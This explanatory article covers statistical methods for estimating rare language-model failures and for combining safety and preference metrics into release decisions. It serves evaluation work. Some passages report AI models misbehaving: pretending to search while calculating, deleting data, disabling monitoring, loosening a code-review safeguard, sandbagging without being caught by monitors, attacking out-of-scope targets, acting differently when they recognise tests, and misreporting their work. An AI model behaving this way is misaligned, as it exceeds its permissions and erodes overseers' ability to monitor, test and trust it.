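Importance sampling combines a search for failures with an estimate of how often they happen. The developer makes a version of the model that fails more often, samples answers from it, and gives each answer a weight that corrects for the change. For a given prompt, the estimated failure probability is:

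P = (1/k) · Σ [ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ) ] · J(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of k answers from the failure-prone version, q(xᵢ) is the probability that this version gives that answer, and p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model does. J is again the judge's label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the failure-prone version gives a harmful answer 2,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a failure.

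Suppose the original model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, and the other version fails 20% of the time. In 500 answers from the original, the developer would most likely see no failures. In 500 answers from the failure-prone version, the developer would see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/2,000 if that version makes every failure more likely by the same factor. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling from the original would need about 1.25 million answers to be as precise.

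Real savings are smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues used the method on the same 313 harmful requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling tests, described in the previous section. Their weighted estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in answer to harmless but leading questions. The method saved more work on flattery, which was the rarer fault.

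The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, that many samples will contain one failure on average, but seeing one failure is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. They estimated a failure rate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, which no direct test could confirm. Such a figure is safer to read as "extremely rare" than as a measurement.

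The method fails if the modified version rarely or never fails in some of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the weights of those failures become extremely large, so the estimate can swing wildly or collapse. For example, suppose the original gives harmful blunt instructions in 1 in 20,000 answers and writes stories containing the same information equally often. The modified version gives blunt instructions 20% of the time but writes a harmful story only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no harmful stories, so the estimate will be about half the true value, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. If a harmful story does turn up, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 10%, which is 1,000 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a single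 run can be far off. A standard precaution is to draw some of the samples from the original model and account for this in the weights, which limits how large they can get.

The judge's false alarms also distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. In the earlier example with 500 samples, a real failure has a weight of 1/2,000, but a harmless answer has a weight of about 1.25 because the original model gives harmless answers slightly more often. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer, the estimate rises by 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true failure probability. People should therefore review the flagged answers, starting with those that have the largest weights.

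Angell and colleagues needed the models' weights to make the failure-prone versions, so outsiders can't use their method on most commercial models. They also tested only single questions and models that don't reason before answering. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through the answers and shifts more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading towards a failure. It still uses signals from inside the model to identify those answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts similar techniques from statistical physics and chemistry, and suggests using the samples to study what rare outputs look like as well as how common they are. Knowing what they look like may be more useful to a developer who wants to fix a failure.

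### Guaranteed lower limits

The estimates so far can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed lower limit on a prompt's failure probability, provided the judge labels answers correctly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its possible answers form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. The method searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches may contain more harmful answers, but these could only increase the sum, so it never exceeds the true probability.

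In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of about 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no harmful answers, which gave an upper limit of about 10% on the probability of one. At the same randomness setting, the tree search gave a lower limit of 1.3 in a million. The true probability could lie anywhere between these limits. A larger direct sample would lower the upper limit, because this one contained only a few dozen short answers.

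A high lower limit can prove that a model is too dangerous to release, but a low one is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. To prove an upper limit this way, a developer would have to add up the probabilities of nearly all the harmless answers, which are far too numerous. The guarantee also covers only answers that are harmful by the judge's criteria. In most of these experiments the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so an answer could count as harmful just for containing one.

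### Forecasting the worst prompts

A deployed model receives many prompts that nobody has tested, and some of them will be more dangerous than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how dangerous the worst of these will be. They first measure the probability that the model fails on each of, say, 1,000 test prompts. The highest of these probabilities estimates the level that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 exceeds. They then extend this pattern to rarer prompts.

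To do so, the researchers convert each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is nearly a straight line at high scores:

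ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. One prompt in n exceeds the score ψₙ, so S(ψₙ) = 1/n, and therefore −ln n = aψₙ + b. Solving for the score gives:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting the score back into a probability pₙ gives a simpler rule:

−ln pₙ = C · n^(1/a)

where C = e^(b/a). Each time n grows tenfold, −ln pₙ shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.3%. The values of −ln pₙ are 6.91 and 5.81, so the factor is 5.81/6.91, or 0.841. Applying it twice more gives the forecast:

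| Share of prompts | −ln pₙ | Failure probability exceeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.81 | 0.3% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.89 | 0.76% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.11 | 1.6% | Forecast |

In a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the developer should therefore expect the model to fail on the worst prompt about 1.6% of the time. A user who tries that prompt once will probably get a safe answer, but someone who repeats it 100 times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

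The forecast is sensitive to the few highest measurements. If the 1-in-1,000 level had been 0.2% instead of 0.3%, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 level would have been 0.65%. If it had been 0.5%, the forecast would have been 4.4%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores instead of two points, which reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

They tested the method on older Claude models, using automatically written prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The main method's average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must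 have been far off. Most of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the errors averaged less than two percentage points.

The researchers mostly measured the probability that a model would write one particular harmful sentence, because this costs less than sampling and judging full answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled answers and checked each for a revealing keyword. The average error was only about a factor of 1.5. This is encouraging because sampled answers are closer to what a developer cares about, though an answer can contain the keyword and still be useless to an attacker.

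The main assumption is that the test prompts come from the same population as deployment prompts. Even if they do, the test may be too small to include a rare kind of prompt that causes most of the failures. If such prompts make up 1 in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low.

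Schwarzer and Niekum found this kind of error on real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured how likely a model's reply was to begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low. They propose training models so that the forecasts become more accurate. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The language models were small, and a model trained this way may learn to score well without becoming safer, so a developer would need a separate measurement to check the result.

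Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion in deployment would be extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Attackers also change their prompts in response to the model, so a forecast based on last month's attacks may not apply to next month's.

### Estimating rare failures without access to the model's weights

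Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how rare a failure is using only prompts and answers, so outsiders can test commercial models too. They start with 1,000 random prompts, rank the answers by severity and keep the worst 10%. From these they generate new prompts, rejecting any whose answers are less severe than the cutoff. The new set represents the worst tenth of all prompts, so its own worst 10% represents the worst hundredth. The process continues until enough answers in the set count as failures. The estimate is:

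P = 0.1^(number of cutoffs) × share of failures in the final set

In one test, a failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes money and computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate was 0.001 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000, and took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one failure on average. The advantage grows for rarer failures, since estimating a rate ten times lower takes only 900 more queries.

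Eshra and colleagues tested their method only on overlong and repetitive answers. Both are easy to grade by degree, and the method needs those grades to identify which harmless answers are closest to failure. A judge that only labels answers "safe" or "unsafe" would not provide that information. The prompts were unlike anything people normally type, because the researchers built them from random points in another model's vocabulary. Changing that model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100. The researchers therefore describe their results as comparisons on a fixed set of prompts, not as predictions of how often users will see these failures.

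### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, described in the first section, replays users' past requests. In the full procedure of Williams and colleagues, an automated audit first searches the new model's answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. The researchers then set fixed instructions for the judge for every known kind and measure how often each occurs. After release, they run the same measurements on real traffic, so anyone with the figures can check how accurate the predictions were.

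The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For the 13 large changes mentioned in the first section, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's hard-case sets. But a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation had a smaller lead: it was right in 20 cases and the hard-case sets in 16.

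The predicted rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000 messages, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were around ten times as big. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

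Williams and colleagues also compared their predictions with the simple assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall by the measure they had chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. The team made the final predictions after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real results.

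To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users' messages are the same, any difference from its real behaviour must come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, for example because tools such as web search behaved differently. Without these flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI can probably reduce the simulation errors with better engineering. Changes in what users ask are harder to predict, especially if a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

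OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Unknown kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common than that for an audit to find them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 messages. They found none, so they could rule out, with 95% confidence, new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 messages.

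Developers can detect rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations that seem risky, then weighting the results to match real use. If a type of failure occurred in 1 in 10 million conversations overall, but only within a particular 1% of them, it would occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations in that group. But a developer who chose the wrong 1% would miss the failure altogether. Importance sampling has the same weakness.

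Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and 64% of the time the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better. This is good enough for a rough check on a company's figures. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so the method might work less well for other companies' models.

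### GPT-6 Astra's coding work

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run commands and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work for its own employees, another model imitated the tools' responses and could run code in a copy of the original workspace. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 tasks, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4.

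Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 for Sol (0.135%). Severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without permission and disabling monitoring systems. To carry out one user's request for an emergency change, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live. The counts are small, and if we treat them as independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks.

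The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which could explain some of the difference between 34 and 73. It looked for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI warns that the results are more informative about risks inside the company than about use by customers, whose tasks are different.

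### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real conversations but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of test prompts. In a test with 3,000 prompts, it would behave normally on only about 30, and there is a 74% chance that it would not fail on any of them. The developer would then report a failure rate below 0.1%, although the true rate is 1%. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model fails in tests.

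Traditional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated replays as tests, so the replays seem to contain very few clues that they are tests.

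The coding simulation was less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so the suspicion the models expressed doesn't explain the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without writing this down, and filtering on its reasoning won't catch that.

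Apollo found signs that Astra recognised it was being tested in 41% to 51% of its answers, depending on how long the model reasoned. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour, including the 20,000 runs without a falsified label, as substantial evidence about Astra. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulated task, but the rate in real research could be above that limit.

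A model can also look worse than it is because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, these rates overstate the danger in real use. The institute is running further experiments to test this.

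### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on what access the developer has and how rare the failure is. Judge errors and test recognition can affect every method, but the table lists each problem only under the methods it affects most.

| Method | What it needs | How rare a failure it reaches | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling with the rule of three | Many independent trials | About 3/n, so one in a million takes three million clean trials | A judge that misses failures; a model that recognises the test |
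| Importance sampling | The model's weights and a version that fails more often | About 1 in 10,000 for one prompt, from 500 samples | Failures that the modified version rarely produces; false alarms with large weights |
| Guaranteed lower limit | The probability of each token and signals from inside the model | Below one in a million for one prompt | A judge that labels harmless answers as harmful; treating a low limit as proof of safety |
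| Extreme-value forecasting | Failure probabilities for 100 to 1,000 prompts | Prompts up to 1,000 times rarer than the test can show | Kinds of prompt missing from the test; attackers who adapt |
| Black-box tail estimation | Prompts, answers and a severity score for each answer | About 1 in 3,000 from 3,700 queries | Prompts unlike those in real use; a judge that can't grade near misses |
| Deployment simulation | Recent real conversations and realistic tools | About 1 in 200,000 messages | New kinds of use; unrealistic tools that reveal the test; misbehaviour that the judge can't see |

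## How to put the numbers in one report and decide on release

Suppose a company has two candidates to replace its current chat model. People prefer candidate A's answers to the current model's 58% of the time, and candidate B's 53% of the time. On a hard-case set, 97.2% of A's answers and 97.0% of B's follow the safety rules. A is ahead on both measures, but on the set's 1,000 prompts about self-harm, it breaks the rules 41 times, compared with nine for B. Anyone who saw only the overall percentages would release A.

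### One table for each candidate

The table shows how the company might report on candidate A. The hard-case set has 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories, and changes in percentages are in percentage points.

| Metric | Prompt set | Sample size | Judge | Safeguards | Estimate | 95% interval | Change from current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Representative, held out | 2,000 | People | On | 58% | 55.8–60.2% | +8 |
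| Calibrated score (0 to 1) | Same prompts | 2,000 (people rated 500) | Separate reward model | On | 0.78 | 0.76–0.80 | +0.03 |
| Violations, ordinary use | Representative | 100,000 | Model and people | On | 0.09% | 0.07–0.12% | −0.01 |
| Violations, hard cases | Hard-case set | 10,000 | Model and people | Off | 2.8% | 2.5–3.1% | −0.3 |
| Violations, self-harm | Part of hard-case set | 1,000 | Model and people | Off | 4.1% | 3.0–5.5% | +3.0 |
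| Over-refusals | Legitimate requests | 5,000 | Model and people | On | 1.2% | 0.9–1.5% | −0.2 |
| Attack success in 15 attempts | Attack set | 500 goals | Model and people | On | 9.0% | 6.8–11.8% | −4.0 |
| Average harm, worst 1% of answers (0 to 10) | Hard-case set | 10,000 | People | Off | 6.1 | 5.6–6.6 | +1.4 |

Six rows improve and two get worse. The violation rate in ordinary use falls even though the self-harm rate nearly quadruples, because few ordinary conversations concern self-harm.

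To fill in the last column, the developer has to rerun the current model on the same prompts with the same judge, rather than copy its results from an older report. The developer compares the win rate with 50%, which the current model would score against a copy of itself. A complete report would also give the violation and attack rows twice, once with safeguards on and once with them off.

Every row of the table has to describe the same version of the model, with the same standing instructions and reasoning settings. If the developer runs the safety tests, trains the model further to make its answers more appealing, and then measures the win rate, the table describes two different models, and nobody has tested the safety of the one customers will use.

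Settings can also differ between the models in a comparison. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic averages the older Opus and Sonnet models' results with and without reasoning before the answer, but gives Fable's and Mythos's results only with reasoning. Anthropic explains this and treats all its models the same way, averaging both settings if a model has both. But a customer who always runs Opus with reasoning can't tell from the averages whether the new model is safer.

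*EvalCards* (2025) already proposes a standard card that reports safety results alongside capability results, including the conditions other researchers need to repeat each test. The card also has space for links to outside risk assessments.

### Combining the rows into one score

A table with eight rows doesn't produce a decision, so it is tempting to combine the rows into one score. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, considered three ways to combine a performance score x and a safety score y, both between 0 and 1:

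simple average = (x + y) / 2

root mean square = √((x² + y²) / 2)

distance score = 1 − √(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

They ranked 26 models by the distance score, which measures how close a model comes to a perfect 1 on both scores. The formula favors balance, so a model that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.70, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.64, although both models average 0.7.

With the win rate as x and the overall share of safe answers as y, all three formulas favour candidate A:

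| Composite (out of 100) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| Root mean square | 80.0 | 78.2 |
| Distance score | 70.2 | 66.7 |

The distance score gives safety even less weight here than the simple average does. A small gain in either input raises the score in proportion to how far that input is from 1. A's win rate is 0.42 below 1 and its safety is only 0.028 below, so a small gain in win rate counts 15 times as much as an equal gain in safety. *Libra-Leaderboard* used benchmark scores instead of win rates, so this is not a fair test of the original ranking. But any composite has the same underlying problem, because win rate and safety measure different things and the formula has to set how much a point of each counts relative to the other.

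If the self-harm rate replaces the overall safety rate, A still has the higher simple average, about 77 to B's 76, because its 5-point lead in win rate is larger than B's 3.2-point lead on self-harm. B comes out ahead only if the self-harm rate gets more than 61% of the weight. A company could choose a weight of 50% if it wanted to release A or 70% if it wanted to release B, and either choice would look reasonable to a reader who saw only the final score.

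Composites made only from safety tests have a similar weakness. In 2024, *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, ranked 24 models by their average score on five tests. One test had 100 prompts and another had more than 58,000 questions, but all five counted equally. Readers could see only from the separate results that GPT-4 Turbo models did badly on the social bias test. The researchers also warned that even the best-ranked models were very likely to behave unsafely in some cases.

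A composite score can be useful for sorting a long list of models before looking at them more closely. But when the choice is between two models, it mostly hides the disagreement between the metrics that the company needs to discuss.

### Models that no other model beats on everything

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Suppose a third candidate, C, wins 52% of comparisons, gives 96.8% safe answers and breaks the rules on 12 self-harm prompts. B is better on all three metrics, so the company can drop C without deciding how much each metric matters. A and B both remain because A has a higher win rate and B has a lower failure rate on self-harm prompts.

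Developers often plot this on a chart with one metric on each axis. The models that no other model dominates form the outer edge, called the Pareto frontier. The chart avoids arbitrary weights, but in this example it rules out only one candidate, which nobody would have chosen.

A chart with two axes can also make one model appear to dominate another when a third metric would show otherwise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. With monitorability as a third metric, neither model dominates the other.

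Dominance becomes rarer as the number of metrics grows. If two models are equally good and chance decides which does better on each metric, the probability that one of them wins on all m metrics is 2 × (½)^m. That is 50% for two metrics, 3% for six and 0.2% for ten. With many metrics, almost every candidate will usually be on the frontier.

A model can also stay on the frontier because of a small lead that is due to chance. A's lead over B in overall safety is 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so the two may well be equally safe overall. The developer should check that a lead is larger than the likely error before treating it as a reason to keep a model.

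### Safety limits first, then preference

The company can instead set a maximum rate for each kind of failure in advance, reject every candidate that exceeds a limit, and use preference only to choose among the rest. Suppose it sets a limit of 2% for self-harm, the category in which a bad answer can do the most damage, and 5% for each of the nine milder categories. A candidate passes only if the upper end of its 95% interval in each category is below that category's limit.

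B passes because its nine violations in 1,000 give an interval of 0.5% to 1.7%, while A fails with an interval of 3.0% to 5.5%. B's overall violation rate of 3.0% is higher than its self-harm rate because most of its violations are in the milder categories. If both candidates meet the other limits, the company releases B. Its win-rate interval is 50.8% to 55.2%, so users probably prefer it to the current model, though by less than they prefer A.

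Testing the upper end of the confidence interval means that uncertainty counts against the developer. With 1,000 prompts and a 2% limit, a candidate passes only if it has at most 11 violations. With fewer than 189 prompts, it fails even if it has none, because the test is too small to rule out a rate above 2%. If the rule only required that the rate not be significantly above the limit, a developer could pass more easily by testing less.

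OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the model fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions and accurately telling users what it had done. It was less lazy than earlier models, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. In a composite score, the gain in persistence could have offset these faults. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had let good preference results outweigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o.

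OpenAI could withhold the model without losing much because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. A company whose current product is failing would have more to lose by following such a rule.

### When a limit blocks the safer model

Limits can block a model that breaks the rules less often overall. On the 10,000 hard cases, A has 280 violations and B has 300. A has 32 more self-harm violations than B but 52 fewer violations across the other nine categories. If the company wants to minimise total harm, B is the better choice only if a self-harm violation is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a typical milder one (52/32), which most people would readily accept.

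But the answer depends on how often each category comes up in real use, and the test has equal numbers of prompts in each. If only 1% of hard cases in real use concerned self-harm, a self-harm violation would have to be about 18 times as bad as a milder one for B to cause less harm. That may still be true when the worst outcome is a death and the milder violations are needlessly gory stories, but it is no longer obvious. The company should do this calculation before it sets the limits, because a limit of 2% implies a judgement about severity even if no one has stated it.

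A limit can also keep a worse model in use. Suppose the current model breaks the rules on 4% of self-harm prompts, and a new candidate does so on 1.5%. With 1,000 prompts, the upper end of the candidate's interval is 2.5%, which is above the 2% limit, so the candidate fails. If the company then does nothing, users keep getting the model that breaks the rules more often. The rule should therefore cover the current model too. If both fail, the company could let the candidate replace the current model temporarily, as long as it is clearly better on the row that failed and no worse on the other safety rows. The company should also set a deadline for the replacement to meet the limit.

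A failed test doesn't have to rule out a candidate. The company could change A's standing instructions or train it further, then rerun every test in the table, including the one for over-refusal. If the fix is only in the instructions for the company's own app, customers who build on the model through the API won't get it, so the API version needs a separate release decision.

### Who sets the limit

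Statistics can show whether a model meets a 2% limit, but not whether 2% is the right limit. To help judge that, the company can convert the limit into a number of bad answers. If its service handles 20,000 difficult conversations about self-harm each week, a 2% violation rate means 400 bad answers a week. Deployment simulation can help estimate how many such conversations there are. Clinicians and people with experience of self-harm can then say what harm those answers might cause and what rate they would find tolerable.

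The company also has to set the limit before it sees the results. If executives learn that A's interval ends at 5.5% and then decide that 6% is acceptable, the limit has no effect on the decision. Writing the limit down and giving it to someone outside the product team makes a later change harder to hide.

Developers now mostly set their own limits, and outside experts think this is not enough. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* quotes Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, who welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but wants independent, government-approved regulators to monitor and verify safety. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent testing "critical". A developer that sets its own limit, runs the tests and profits from the release has a conflict of interest, even if its staff are careful. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic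 plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Common limits would stop companies from competing by loosening theirs, but a body run by the developers would not remove the conflict of interest.

### False alarms when there are many categories

When a model must pass every category, a good model can fail by chance alone. Suppose its true violation rate is 1% in each of ten categories and the limit for each is 2%. The table shows its chances of passing if the results are independent.

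| Prompts per category | Most violations allowed | Chance of passing one category | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 70% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 27 | 95% | 59% |
| 4,000 | 62 | Over 99.9% | Over 99% |

With 1,000 prompts per category, the developer would almost certainly reject a model that is well within every limit. Larger tests solve this without loosening the rule. If a larger test is too expensive, the developer can retest the failed categories on new prompts, but it must decide beforehand how many retests to allow. A model whose true rate is exactly 2% passes a 1,000-prompt test about 2% of the time. With ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 18%.

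Testing more categories does not make it easier for a dangerous model to pass. A model that exceeds the limit for self-harm must still pass the self-harm test, and its chance of doing so is at most about 2.5%. The ordinary 95% interval is therefore enough for each category. The wider 99.5% interval is useful for describing whichever of ten categories looks worst, but using it here would put B's upper end at 2.2% and block B unnecessarily.

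When a new model is compared with the current one, each extra category adds another chance of finding a decline that isn't real. Anthropic tests 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. If the new model were identical to the current one and a tester checked every combination separately at the usual 95% level, about three would look significantly worse by chance, and there would be a 94% chance of at least one false alarm.

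Demanding much stronger evidence for each combination would remove most of these false alarms, but would also make the test miss real declines in small categories. Retesting the apparent declines on new prompts is usually better. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of recurring, while a large real decline will probably reappear. The report should state how many comparisons the developer made, so that readers know how many false alarms to expect.

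### How published reports compare

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a real case that resembles candidate A. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received harmless answers.

| Model | API, no added instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% ± 0.13 | 98.79% ± 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% ± 0.20 | n/a |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 98.51% ± 0.14 |

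The overall rate fell by about half a percentage point or less, and Anthropic's summary describes the new models as similar to earlier ones. The summary also mentions some declines in how well the model answered people who discussed suicide and self-harm, and says new standing instructions on claude.ai largely fixed these and some child-safety problems. The table has margins of error and separates the two products, which is much of what a joint report needs. Anthropic warns that older models' scores may differ from those it published before because it has replaced some of the prompts about violence since the previous card.

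*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is more critical. It compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, without testing the models. It found that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines.

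This criticism is a little harsh for the self-harm result, because the executive summary does mention the decline. It is fairer for a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The executive summary doesn't mention this and calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8". A sevenfold increase would be hard to overlook in a table with a column for change.

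Simula also says that the model and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection, whereas Anthropic reports the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's tests. Both can be true, since Anthropic's summary places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on its coding and computer-use tests, which means it did worse than one of them. Each test needs a separate row because a single sentence about prompt injection can't describe these results properly.

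Readers of current reports have to assemble the joint table themselves. In Anthropic's card, the harmlessness results start on page 69 and the capability results on page 251. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate web pages for safe completions, jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and many other subjects. The detail is useful to specialists, but a buyer who wants to know what got worse has to read all of it.

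Published results also often omit the settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and grouped them into one entry for each combination of model, test and metric. It found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need, and 93.9% lacked the setting for sampling randomness. For 180 pairs of models and tests that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none. Some of these details may be in the original documents but missing from the databases the paper used, so actual reporting is probably somewhat better.

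Independent checks are rare too. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Among 181 sets of results from more than one organisation, 52% differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Simula found a related problem in Anthropic's card. Several of the best capability results depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at other companies. It said that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google on comparisons with competitors and on test material that had leaked into training data.

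A long list of metrics also makes selective reporting easier. A developer that runs 20 tests on a model no better than its predecessor can expect one to show a statistically significant change by chance, and may be able to lead with that result if it looks like an improvement. Reporting fewer metrics would not prevent this, because the developer could still choose which ones to publish. A better safeguard is to publish the list of rows, prompt sets and limits before testing, then fill in every row. Hardly anyone seems to do this; the field for a link to such a plan was empty for every test in Reuel and colleagues' collection. The report's summary should also name every row that got significantly worse, however good the others are.

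### What official guidance asks for

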